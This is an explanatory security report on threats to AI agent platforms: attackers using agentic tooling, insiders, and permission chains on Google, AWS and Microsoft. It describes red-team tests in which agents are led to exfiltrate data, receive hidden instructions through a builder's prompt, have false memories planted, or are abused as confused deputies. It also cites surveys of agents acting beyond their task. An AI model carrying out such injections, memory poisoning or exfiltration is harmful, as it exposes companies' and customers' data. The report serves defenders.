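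Microsoft also recorded 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute in the ConnectWise incident, a rate that Greig describes as leaving people no time to respond. Lockouts, an old defence that automatically blocks an account after too many failed attempts, coped fairly well. They made up nearly 98% of the activity. There were over 111,000 failures on 11 October alone, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 each. However, lockouts offer no protection against someone who already has a valid credential, as the attackers did for Cloud Backup.

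#### ARTEX-Harvester

McCarthy and Ramati call one of the roughly dozen campaigns they are tracking ARTEX-Harvester. Between late October and mid-November 2026, they linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator tried stolen credentials, looked for storage that anyone could open, abused public sign-up and password-reset pages, and probed the systems that check logins.

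One successful attack began with stolen credentials for a company's code repositories. The attacker used them to change code so that the build system gave the attacker access to the company's cloud account, then copied the secrets stored there. At the same time, the attacker used a token stolen from a running application to start a program with high privileges. This program collected more tokens from the same machine, and one of them eventually led to control of the whole cluster, the group of machines that ran the company's applications.

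The attack was easy to spot for anyone looking, because the agents labelled their work with words such as "pentest" and numbered their tasks. Wiz's tools detected much of what they did. Blocking their IP addresses would not have helped, because the operator changed address for almost every request and used more than 220 against a single target.

Many of the people running these tools have made the same mistake as WorkOS. ARTEX's control page was originally open to the internet, often with a default password, and the internet-scanning firm Censys counted more than 1,400 exposed control pages. In one case, McCarthy and Ramati used the operator's leaked logs to study an attack from both sides.

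Noisy attacks still take work to handle. Requests to Wiz's incident-response team have tripled, so a company that notices an intrusion may have to wait for outside investigators. A small company with no security staff, such as the furniture shop, would depend heavily on automatic limits and its platform's monitoring.

#### Stolen keys and open flaws in the same attack

ARTEX-Harvester's operator tried public sign-up pages and stolen credentials in parallel. A stolen credential worked, so the operator counts as someone using a compromised account. An investigator would have classified the same person as an external attacker if a sign-up page had worked first. The classification depends on which attempt succeeded, so it is little guide to what the attacker was able or willing to try.

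Railway's attacker did the reverse, starting with a software flaw and then relying on stolen credentials. Attackers can also obtain credentials before they touch the victim's systems. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. They need no special access to begin, because anyone can search public code. If they find a working secret, they can act as the application inside its owner's tenant.

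This makes it risky for the furniture shop to protect against only one type of attacker. If the builder's login is secure but an old test server is still online with a predictable password, the same agents can try both on the same night.

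## What can a malicious or careless insider do on an agent platform?

The company or its platform has already given an insider access, so they don't need to steal a key or exploit a software flaw. Agents add to this long-standing risk because an agent can keep running after its builder leaves, and its actions can appear in the logs under someone else's name. An agent that uses its builder's credentials also gives the builder's access to everyone who can chat with it.

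There are very few publicly documented cases of insiders deliberately misusing an agent platform. Most of the evidence comes from tests, surveys and counts of badly configured agents. The well-documented cases of malicious insiders come from other parts of the technology industry, so they are only analogies.

| Insider | Access held | Possible harm | Trace left | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
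| Builder | The agent's instructions, tools and login settings | Opens company data to strangers or redirects the agent's emails | A record of each change, if the platform keeps one | A second person's approval before publication |
| Customer's administrator | Rules, permissions and logs for every agent in the tenant | Removes protections from all agents at once | Administrative logs, which the administrator may be able to switch off | Copies of the logs that the administrator can't edit |
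| Former employee | Officially none, but perhaps a remembered password or web address | Starts a forgotten agent or uses its secrets | Activity under the agent's name or the former employee's | A new owner and new secrets when someone leaves |
| Operator's employee | Machines, stored secrets and support tools | Reads or changes many customers' data | The operator's internal logs | Customer approval of staff access; hardware that hides running data |

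### The builder

A dishonest builder could once have exposed a Copilot Studio agent while leaving almost no record. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how anyone with the Editor role on an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off its conversation log and publish the result. The same person could then question the agent anonymously from outside the company. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log would record all these changes, but in August 2025 Datadog found that it omitted them.

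Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October 2025. In November, Datadog found that the log was again missing changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging, which a dishonest builder would most want to hide. Logging of these changes was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. An investigator might see that the builder had published a new version of the agent but not that strangers could now use it. Datadog tested this on its own agent and reported no real attacks.

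A builder could also change what the agent does without changing its settings. Dehghantanha gives the example of a developer who plants hidden instructions in an agent's standing prompt. At the furniture shop, one extra sentence could make the support agent send a copy of every order to an outside mailbox. Having a second person approve each new version would make this harder. The shop has few developers, but the support manager could review the changes because an agent's instructions are in ordinary language.

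An employee who only uses agents can do harm too. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes two tests in which the security firm DTEX used Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files and applications on an employee's computer. In one test, the researchers had the agent summarise customer data from Salesforce, a sales database, and paste it into a draft email. In the other, the agent packed up selected files and transferred them. Each test took a few simple instructions and 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, and neither relied on a software flaw.

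Companies would struggle to respond that quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders in which 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work to contain an agent that had exceeded its task. Working out who was responsible could take even longer. If the company doesn't keep the prompts, it may be unable to tell whether an employee ordered the transfer, hostile text caused it or the agent made a mistake.

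#### Carelessness

A well-meaning builder can produce the same exposed agent by accident. Microsoft lists agents without a login as a common mistake and explains that builders often switch the login off for a test. If they forget to switch it back on, anyone with the link can use the agent. The result resembles Datadog's malicious scenario, except that the careless builder probably leaves the conversation log running.

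Copilot Studio warns builders when they turn off an agent's login and again when they publish the agent. These warnings won't do much to stop a builder who intends to restore the login the next day. Administrators have a stronger control, which is to forbid agents without a login across the whole tenant.

Several other mistakes on Microsoft's list also start as shortcuts:

- A builder pastes an API key into the agent's definition while fixing a fault. Colleagues who can open the definition can then read the key, even if they have no access to the service behind it.
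- An agent chooses email recipients while it runs. This is convenient for notifications, but it lets a hostile message supply the address.
- A builder copies an agent together with its tools, or leaves a tool connected after the project that needed it has ended.

Some of these mistakes are common. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' working agents over 12 weeks. In 19% of them, the settings contained keys or tokens that never expired. Almost 23% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning the agent would start work on a request it couldn't properly verify.

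These figures describe Arrakis's customers and may not hold for other companies, but they are better evidence than a questionnaire because Arrakis looked at the agents themselves. An outside attacker who finds one of those keys benefits equally whether the builder was careless or dishonest.

### The customer's administrator

An administrator can do what a builder can, but to every agent. In Copilot Studio, administrators decide which outside services agents may connect to, how widely builders may share them and whether agents can run without a login. A malicious administrator could relax these rules for the whole company, or give one agent permission to read every mailbox.

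The platform would normally log such changes, but an administrator may be able to turn the logs off or delete them. The shop could send a copy of the logs to a separate account that the administrator can't edit, and require a second person to approve changes that affect every agent.

A careless administrator is more likely to do too little. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% of 418 IT and security professionals said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, yet 68% were confident they could see what agents they had. In the survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the previous 30 days.

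Respondents may have meant different things by "unknown agent". It could be a harmless script that somebody forgot to register, or a sales assistant with access to every contract. The missing 30-day records are the more worrying result, because without them a company can't check which kind it has found.

### People who have left

When the shop's builder resigns, somebody will presumably close the builder's account and collect the laptop, but the support agent will keep answering tickets. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" if its owner has left or the company has deactivated the owner's account. Such agents can still run and read data, but nobody is responsible for checking their settings.

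Obsidian Security, a security firm, warns that an orphaned agent can keep reaching data through the connection its builder set up, even after the company disables the builder's account. How long this lasts probably depends on the credential. A database password would keep working, but a token tied to the builder's login may fail when the directory rejects its renewal, and somebody would then notice that the agent had broken. While the connection works, the database log records the agent's daily customer lookups under the former employee's name, which could easily mislead an investigator.

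An agent identity avoids that confusion because it doesn't depend on the builder's account. But the agent still needs a new owner, and many companies haven't settled who that should be. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey of 228 professionals in which responsibility for agents' access was split between parts of the organisation.

#### Agents that nobody uses

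Arrakis found that about 76% of enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some of the agents idle for 60 days are still in use, since one that prepares quarterly accounts can go almost three months between runs, so the 180-day figure is a better estimate of how many agents companies have forgotten.

An unused agent can still be dangerous if somebody can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that was reachable from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and "unsigned" means the program can't verify who sent the request. If Arrakis counts agents as dormant after 60 days, about 19% of enabled agents were dormant and had such a webhook.

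This matters for former employees because they may remember the address. Closing their accounts doesn't change the address, and the agent will still start with the access it had before. A builder who expected to be dismissed could also schedule an agent to run after their account is closed.

Only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for shutting agents down. In the survey of 202 leaders, organisations had paused or ended about 30% of their agent trials, and many had not removed the credentials and access they had set up for them.

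Microsoft's inventory of Copilot Studio agents shows each agent's owner and usage, and administrators can quarantine an agent before deciding whether to delete it. Quarantine suits this problem well because the owner of the quarterly accounts agent can ask for it back. When the shop's builder leaves, the shop should also replace every secret the builder knew and any web address that starts an agent. The support agent can continue under a new owner.

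#### Twin brothers and 96 databases

A criminal case from 2025 shows how little time an employer may have to revoke a fired worker's access. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that hosted systems used by more than 45 US federal agencies, according to CyberInsider. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* reports that the contractor fired both on 18 February 2025. The Department of Justice alleged that the brothers blocked others from changing government databases, and that Muneeb then deleted about 96 of them on or about the day of the firing. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking.

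No AI agents were involved, but the employer, like a platform operator, held many customers' data. Ending the brothers' access before telling them they were dismissed might have prevented the damage. On an agent platform, the employer would also have to stop or reassign the brothers' agents before that conversation. The Record reports that both brothers already had convictions for cybercrime, which a background check could have revealed.

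### The operator's own staff

The intruders at Vercel and Railway used the platforms' own systems to decrypt customers' secrets. An employee with the same access could decrypt them without breaking in. At the furniture shop's platform, such an employee might read the database password, customers' tickets or the model's replies, and the shop's own logs would not show it.

Known thefts by AI companies' staff have targeted the employer's secrets rather than customers' data. A former Google engineer, since convicted, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice. The engineer uploaded the pages to a personal Google Cloud account. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the indictment alleged this evaded Google's data loss prevention systems. Nothing in the case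 suggests that the engineer used Google's agent platform.

People hired under false identities, like the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases, are harder to screen because a background check covers the person whose identity was stolen, not the person being hired. DTEX's Alex Desmond warns that AI tools would make it easier for such workers to steal data. Such a hire at a platform operator could eventually reach customers' systems as well as the employer's.

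#### Access approval and logging

Large cloud providers offer some customers access approval, which requires support staff to get the customer's permission before opening its data. This is a good defence against a curious support worker, but it is weaker against an engineer who controls the machines and may have other ways to reach the data. It also requires an approver who can judge the request, and the furniture shop might accept every request that mentions an urgent fault.

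Providers can also give customers a log of when staff opened the customers' data. Customers can then question an access, but only after it has happened. Because the provider writes the log, customers have to trust that it is complete and that the employee under suspicion couldn't edit it.

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing makes customers less dependent on the operator's honesty. The processor encrypts the memory of a running virtual machine, so staff who control the host computer can't read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of which software the machine loaded, and the customer can check it before sending any data.

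Running each agent in its own confidential machine is slow and wasteful. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds, and AMD's processors support only around 500 such machines per server. Their system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential machine and arranges the software inside it by privilege:

1. A small monitor has the highest privilege. It controls which parts of memory the other software can reach.
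2. Below it, an orchestrator starts the agents and checks what they try to do.
3. The agents and the language model have the lowest privilege. Agents have no direct network access, so they must ask the orchestrator to contact a tool or another agent.

Omega runs the model on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has its own memory protection, and encrypts the connection to it. It also keeps a tamper-evident log and sends users the relevant part with each result.

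The orchestrator can enforce rules that the user attaches to a task, such as a list of permitted email addresses or a limit of one purchase. These rules also offer some protection against a dishonest builder. If the support manager correctly wrote a rule allowing email only to the customer who submitted the ticket, a hidden instruction to copy orders elsewhere would fail.

On tasks such as managing orders on a test website, each step took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with a separate confidential machine for each agent. Steps took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, which share one operating system. The 36% figure doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems. A new agent starts in about a tenth of a second with Omega, 181 times faster than a separate confidential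 machine.

The comparison of task speeds leaves out the extra time needed to calculate attestation measurements. Checking the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these results. Checking a task's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. None of these delays would matter much for an agent that answers support emails.

The prototype does not yet include the hardware separation between privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a small test that adding it would slow tasks by at most 0.03%. They also proved that the attestation protocol works as intended, assuming the underlying hardware does too. The measurements show that the design slows tasks very little, but they don't establish whether the finished system would keep a hostile agent inside its compartment.

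Omega excludes physical attacks, but an operator's employee may be one of the few people who can walk up to the server. The hardware also stops protecting data once the agent sends it to an outside tool. Staff at the ticketing company could still read the tickets, even though the shop's orders would be hidden from the cloud operator while the agent worked on them.

### Are malicious insiders rare, or seldom detected?

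Malicious insiders account for only a few per cent of the breaches in the large annual counts. Deliberate misuse probably is uncommon, because most employees work under their real names and risk convictions like those in the Google and Akhter cases. Someone working under a false identity from another country risks much less.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because destruction is easier to notice than copying. The deletion of 96 databases was bound to attract attention, but the Google engineer copied documents for about 11 months.

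Some companies find insiders because they look for them. Cross's *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room during a routine sweep on 30 September 2026. OpenAI used its own models to analyse data from the device and identify an engineer as the suspect. Without the sweep, the case might not have become public. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the engineer, who faces a criminal charge. The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since described contacts between the engineer and a Saudi royal. These are allegations, and the device had nothing to do with an agent platform.

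*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access. For agents, the equivalent of a sweep for listening devices would be a regular review of every agent's settings and recent activity. Nearly half of the organisations in the survey of 202 leaders would find this difficult because they lack a reliable list of agents or a complete record of what each one did.

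The small number of known cases on agent platforms is therefore only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, especially since the platforms are new, and it isn't evidence that misuse is common. Careless builders probably far outnumber dishonest ones, since Arrakis found many exposed agents and most employees don't want to harm their employer. A small company can reasonably start by listing its agents and checking that each has an owner and requires a login, which would also uncover some of what a dishonest builder had left behind.

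## How does one compromised identity reach the rest of an organisation's cloud?

An attacker who controls the furniture shop's support agent has the agent's permissions, and some of those may give access to other identities with further permissions. LiteLLM's attacker moved this way, from the company's agent platform to its owner's GitHub token and from there to a public release. Since 2025, security researchers have tested how far such chains can extend on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. They reported no attacks on real customers, and nearly every test assumed the attacker already had some access.

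### Chains of permissions

Suppose the shop runs three agents, each with its own execution role. One answers support tickets, one tracks stock and one places orders with suppliers. An attacker who controls the support agent could move on in four ways:

- Read a secret. If the agent's role can open the shop's backups, the attacker may find a database password in them.
- Take on another role. The agent's role might allow this outright. The attacker might also be able to run code on a machine that has a more powerful role, because the machine supplies that role's credentials to programs running on it.
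- Call another agent. The support agent may have no permission to order furniture, but if it can send requests to the ordering agent, the ordering agent can become a confused deputy.
- Change another agent. An attacker who edits the ordering agent's code or stored memories can affect what it does the next time somebody uses it, even if the shop has regained control of the support agent by then.

The shop could map this by drawing an arrow from each identity to every other identity that it can take on, call or change, or whose secrets it can read. The support agent's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows, in any number of steps. The agent's own list of permissions shows only the first step. A reviewer reading that list might see that the support agent can call the stock agent, which seems harmless, but would have to check the stock agent's role to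 learn that the stock agent can change the ordering agent.

Wildcard permissions that let every agent in an account call every other agent create six one-way call paths among three agents and 380 among 20. An attacker who controls any one of the 20 can call the other 19 directly.

Running each agent in its own virtual machine doesn't remove any of these arrows. Railway's attacker had to break out of a build, but the researchers who tested Google's and Amazon's agents mostly sent requests that the cloud provider accepted because the identity behind them had permission.

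### Google's default identity

Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, which newer documentation calls Agent Runtime, supplies a default identity for agents whose builders don't choose one. Google calls this identity a service agent, but it is a service account, not an AI agent. Google creates and manages it so that Google's services can work inside a customer's project, the unit in which Google groups cloud resources. Agents in the same project that use the default identity share one service agent.

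In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers from the security firm Palo Alto Networks tested what this identity could reach by building a malicious agent and deploying it themselves. The test therefore measured the damage such an agent could do, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

The agent contained a tool that returned the service agent's credentials whenever somebody called it. With those credentials, the researchers could list every storage bucket (a named store of files) in the customer's project and read its contents. If the shop's support agent ran this way, it could read any staff records or database backups in the same project, even though it needed only a folder of assembly instructions.

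The credentials also worked on part of Google's own infrastructure. The researchers used them to download private container images that form the core of the service and that ordinary customer accounts could not open. They also saw the names of other restricted images. A file from the agent's deployment mentioned an internal Google bucket, but the credentials could not open it. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing production images, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code in other customers' agents. Reading the images could still help an attacker look for flaws, as Railway's code did for its attacker.

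#### Gmail, Calendar and Drive

The service agent's token also appeared to cover Google Workspace, but it did not give access to anyone's email, because Google requires both an OAuth scope and a permission for a request. The scope limits which services a token can work with, and the permission determines what the identity may do there.

By default, the token's scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The service agent lacked the permissions to use those services, so the token could not access them. Unit 42 still considers the scopes a latent risk. If an administrator later granted the missing permissions for some other purpose, the scopes would not stop someone with a stolen token from using them.

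#### From updating an agent to reading the project

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) shows one way an attacker could get a malicious agent into place. The researchers, from the security firm XM Cyber, started with an account that could update an existing agent. They replaced the agent's currency-conversion tool with a version that gave them remote control of the machine it ran on. The next time somebody used the tool, the researchers could take the service agent's credentials.

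Those credentials let them read every chat session and agent memory in the project, as well as the storage buckets. The original account needed no storage permissions, because the platform accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account. At the furniture shop, a builder who could update the support agent but not open the finance team's files could have read those files through the agent, and so could a thief with the builder's token.

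Shparaga and Hasson found a shorter route in Ray on Vertex AI, which runs large computing jobs on groups of machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could follow a link in Google's console and get full control of the group's main machine. The credentials on that machine could read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

The identity on that machine also had permission to create tokens for other service accounts. This overly broad permission could have extended the chain much further, but the token's narrow scope blocked those requests. In Unit 42's test, by contrast, the scopes were too broad and missing permissions limited the access.

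#### Google's response

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which identities agents use, and advised customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed its deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. But in July 2026, Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still listed the default identity as one of the two kinds of service account an agent can use.

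A newer option gives each agent its own identity. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended this only for test environments. The later *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* omits that advice, although Google still labelled the feature a preview in July 2026. By default, an agent with its own identity can use models and reach its own logs, sessions and memories, but not the project's storage buckets. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity*, other accounts can't impersonate the agent's identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

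Google also ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, so a copied token fails anywhere else. This would probably have stopped Unit 42 from using the stolen credentials outside the agent, but malicious code inside the agent could still use them there, so the narrower permissions are the more important protection. The builder has to choose this kind of identity in the deployment settings; otherwise the agent uses a service account, as before.

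### Amazon's starter toolkit

The AgentCore starter toolkit lets a builder deploy an agent with a few commands. It sets up a place for the agent to run, a memory store, a repository for its packaged program and an execution role. Unit 42 found that the role's permissions covered resources throughout the customer's AWS account, not just the ones the toolkit had created for that agent:

| Wildcard permission over | What an attacker with the role could do |
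|---|---|
| Agents' memories | Read or alter what other agents had stored about their conversations |
| Container images | Download any packaged program in the account, including ones unrelated to agents |
| Code interpreters | Run code with another tool's permissions |
| Agent runtimes | Call any other agent, including more powerful ones |

The researchers called this "Agent God Mode". They assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent with such a role.

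The permission over memories was not enough by itself, because the attacker also needed the identifier of the target's memory store. The researchers used a second permission to download another agent's container image and found the identifier in a file inside it. They could then read or change that agent's memories. A reviewer who looked only at the memory permission might have concluded that the unknown identifier protected the conversations.

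If the shop had deployed its agents with the toolkit, an attacker who controlled the stock agent could have read customers' conversations with the support agent. The attacker could also have added a false memory, such as a new address for returned furniture. The support agent might then have given customers that address, even if no one had sent the agent a hostile ticket.

Hostile text alone would not always be enough to start this chain, because downloading an image requires running code or commands with the role's credentials. An agent that can only look up stock levels would therefore be harder to exploit than one with a general tool for running code.

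Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said the roles that the toolkit creates automatically "should never be used in a production system", and its documentation now describes them as suitable for development and testing. AWS's security team recommends that customers write a narrower role for each production agent.

That advice doesn't fully solve the problem if test and production agents share an AWS account. The toolkit's wildcards cover the whole account, so an attacker could use a forgotten test agent to read a production agent's code and memories, even if the production agent has a carefully written role. AWS's sample policy for execution roles also allows an agent to download any image from the account's store in its region, so the first step of Unit 42's chain is still possible.

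#### Borrowing an interpreter's role

A code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent can run code it has written, for example to forecast sofa sales from past orders. AWS's standard interpreter comes without credentials, but customers can create their own interpreters and attach an execution role that lets the code read files or use other AWS services.

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, written after the platform's preview release in July 2025, showed that any person or agent allowed to run code in such an interpreter can use its role. If the forecasting interpreter could read all the shop's sales records, an employee without that access could send it code to fetch them.

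Someone reviewing the role's trust policy would see only the AgentCore service listed as able to assume the role. The employee would not appear there, because their access comes from a different permission, on the interpreter.

AWS offers a "Sandbox" setting that restricts which services an interpreter can contact. Sonrai found that many requests failed with this setting on, but several operations on stored files still worked. At the time, customers also couldn't attach a list of permitted users to an individual interpreter. They could restrict access centrally only with an organisation-wide rule, which most developers don't have the authority to write.

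BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* extended this finding in 2026 to the runtimes that host agents, to harnesses (runtimes with a ready-made agent) and to custom browsers. The attacker in these tests already had an AWS identity with certain permissions. For runtimes and harnesses, the attacker needed only one permission, which lets its holder run commands with full control of the agent's virtual machine and so obtain the execution role's credentials.

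These commands run alongside the agent and don't pass through the model, so instructions to the agent and filters on its conversations offer no protection. AWS's ready-made full-access policy includes permission to run them, so an attacker who steals a login with that policy can take the roles of many of the account's agents. Runtimes that accept only signed web tokens reject these commands. Interpreters and browsers without an execution role have no credentials to steal.

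The attacker can use an existing resource or create a new one:

- An existing resource requires fewer permissions, but the attacker has to know its identifier and gets only the role already attached to it.
- Creating a new resource requires permission to create it and pass a role to it, but the attacker can choose any role that AgentCore can assume. The login with which the shop's builder deploys agents may well have these permissions.

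Using an existing resource is also less likely to be noticed than creating one. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the creation of runtimes and interpreters but not the commands later sent to them. Customers can turn on logging of these commands, which shows who sent each one and when, but not what it contained. AWS automatically keeps the commands sent to runtimes and harnesses in another log, but customers have to set up equivalent logging for interpreters. AWS provides no log of what happened inside a custom browser session.

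AWS recommends giving the command permission only to identities that need to run commands directly. BeyondTrust adds that an attacker who steals a role can do only what the role allows, so a narrower role reduces the damage.

### Microsoft's agent blueprints

An Entra Agent ID blueprint obtains tokens for every agent made from it, according to Microsoft's *Agent service principals*. An attacker who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any of those agents.

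Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrated that this control extends to agents in another tenant. A company can have several Microsoft tenants, for example one for itself and one for each subsidiary. In Datadog's test, the chain ran from a parent company to its subsidiary:

1. The attacker controlled an account with the Agent ID Administrator role in the parent company's tenant, and used it to add a credential to a blueprint there. The blueprint had no agents in that tenant.
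2. A guest account in the parent's directory led the attacker to the subsidiary. The new credential worked in the subsidiary's tenant as well, because an administrator there had previously approved the blueprint.
3. The attacker found an agent that helped locked-out employees by issuing temporary passes for their accounts.
4. Acting as that agent, the attacker issued a pass for the subsidiary's Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant. The pass bypassed both the password and multi-factor authentication.

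The test started with a compromised administrator and an agent with unusually powerful permissions. If the agent could only have read product descriptions, the attacker would have gained little. Datadog notes that ordinary applications shared between tenants carry the same risk, but one blueprint can control many agents with different permissions.

Microsoft tries to keep the most dangerous permissions away from agents, but it blocked only 97 of the 1,041 permissions, across 79 services, that Compass Security tried to give an agent. Some of those it allowed were almost as powerful as those it blocked. For example, it blocked a permission to manage all registered applications but allowed another that can update them and add credentials to them.

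Microsoft also doesn't let agents hold the Global Administrator role, but an agent can have permission to assign roles. In one test, a blueprint's owner acted as such an agent and assigned Global Administrator to their own account. A threat model that just copies the list of forbidden roles would therefore understate what an agent could do.

Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who could control blueprints and agents, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could make every tested change to a blueprint. The two roles that manage ordinary applications could not control agents. The research took two weeks and did not cover Conditional Access rules, so the results may differ in a tenant where those rules are strict.

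An attacker can also start outside the company. In another of Compass Security's tests, the attacker created a blueprint in a separate tenant and sent an administrator a link to approve it. Once the administrator approved it, the attacker could create agents inside the administrator's tenant and use the approved permissions. This resembles consent phishing, but the attacker can create new identities as well as access existing data.

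Copilot Studio agents are less exposed to attacks through a blueprint because Microsoft controls theirs, but customers have to trust Microsoft to protect it.

#### The administrator role that reached too far

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reported that people with Microsoft Entra's Agent ID Administrator role could take over accounts unrelated to agents, although Microsoft's documentation said the role could manage only agent-related objects. In Entra, an application's account inside a tenant is called a service principal. Someone with the role could become the owner of any application's service principal, add a credential and sign in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role.

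Silverfort suspects the flaw arose because Microsoft built agent identities on top of service principals. A rule that let the role change agents' owners apparently applied to other service principals too.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) reports that attempts to use the role to take ownership of these accounts now fail with a "Forbidden" error.

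Few companies had assigned the role when Silverfort checked its customers' tenants, but about 99% had at least one privileged service principal that an attacker could target. Just over half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100 of them. More companies will presumably assign the role as they acquire agents to manage.

The fix did not affect the chain that Datadog demonstrated. When Datadog ran its test in May, a month after the fix, the role could still add credentials to blueprints because its purpose is to manage agents. A company should therefore protect the role as carefully as its other powerful administrator roles. Entra's administration pages did not mark the role as privileged, which made this need easy to overlook. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct the marking.

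### Are broad defaults a vulnerability?

Google and AWS responded to the findings about their defaults mainly with documentation and advice, while Microsoft changed its software to fix the flaw in the administrator role.

| Test | Access at the start | Permission that allowed the next step | Furthest reach | Response and present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, Google | A malicious agent already deployed | Default read access to storage | Every bucket in the project, and some private Google images | New documentation; the default identity was still in use in July 2026 |
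| Shparaga and Hasson, Google | Permission to update an agent | The agent's use of the default identity | Chats, memories and buckets in the project | "Working as intended" in January 2026 |
| Unit 42, Amazon | Control of an agent with the toolkit's role | Wildcards over images, memories and other agents | Other agents' code and conversations | A warning against production use |
| Sonrai Security and BeyondTrust, Amazon | An AWS identity that can run code or commands in another resource | The role attached to that resource | Whatever the role allows | AWS advises customers to restrict the command permission |
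| Datadog Security Labs, Microsoft | An Agent ID Administrator's account | Adding a credential to a blueprint | Control of a second tenant | Part of the documented design; it still worked in May 2026 |
| Silverfort, Microsoft | An Agent ID Administrator's account | Ownership of any service principal | Control of the tenant | Fixed by 9 April 2026 |

The argument for customer responsibility rests partly on what the vendors had already disclosed. A 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, stated that service agents might be able to read all the Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* acknowledges that predefined roles "often contain more permissions than you need" and says customers can create narrower ones. Google also can't know in advance which bucket an agent will need.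 If agents could read no buckets by default, many builders' first agents would fail until somebody granted the right permission.

Defenders of the defaults can also point out that a person who changes a program normally gains the program's access. BeyondTrust notes that Amazon's ordinary virtual machines have supplied credentials to their programs in much the same way for years. On this view, the mistake in Shparaga and Hasson's scenario is letting someone update an agent when they shouldn't have its access.

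Shparaga and Hasson consider it a privilege escalation because permission to update an agent doesn't include permission to read chats or files. The customer didn't set the service agent's permissions and may not know that it exists. If the shop's administrator let a junior builder update one agent, the administrator would have to check the permissions of a second identity, created by Google, to learn that the builder could now read the finance team's files. Unit 42 goes further and calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design".

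Security firms don't apply the word "vulnerability" consistently either. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) used it for a similar problem in Dialogflow, Google's service for building conversational agents. An attacker with access to one conversational agent could take over a service agent with broad permissions. The advisory calls the flaw critical in its text but labels it "Low".

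Much of the disagreement depends on whether the behaviour contradicts the documentation and whether customers can change it. Silverfort's finding was clearly a vulnerability by both tests, since the role exceeded its documented limits and customers could not correct this. Google's access to storage buckets is harder to classify, because the documentation mentioned such access and customers could supply another account. Customers could not edit the Workspace scopes, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible, although by default the missing permissions prevented any harm.

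AWS's case on the AgentCore toolkit became stronger once it added the warning. Before that, a builder could reasonably expect an official deployment tool to create a role suitable for the agent it deployed. AWS itself told Unit 42 that the toolkit's permissions did not follow least privilege.

Google's newer agent identity also weakens the argument that a default must be broad to be useful. An agent with that identity can run, keep records and remember conversations without access to read every bucket, and the builder can add access to particular data later. Google could make it the default for new agents, perhaps once it leaves preview, without breaking agents that depend on the old identity.

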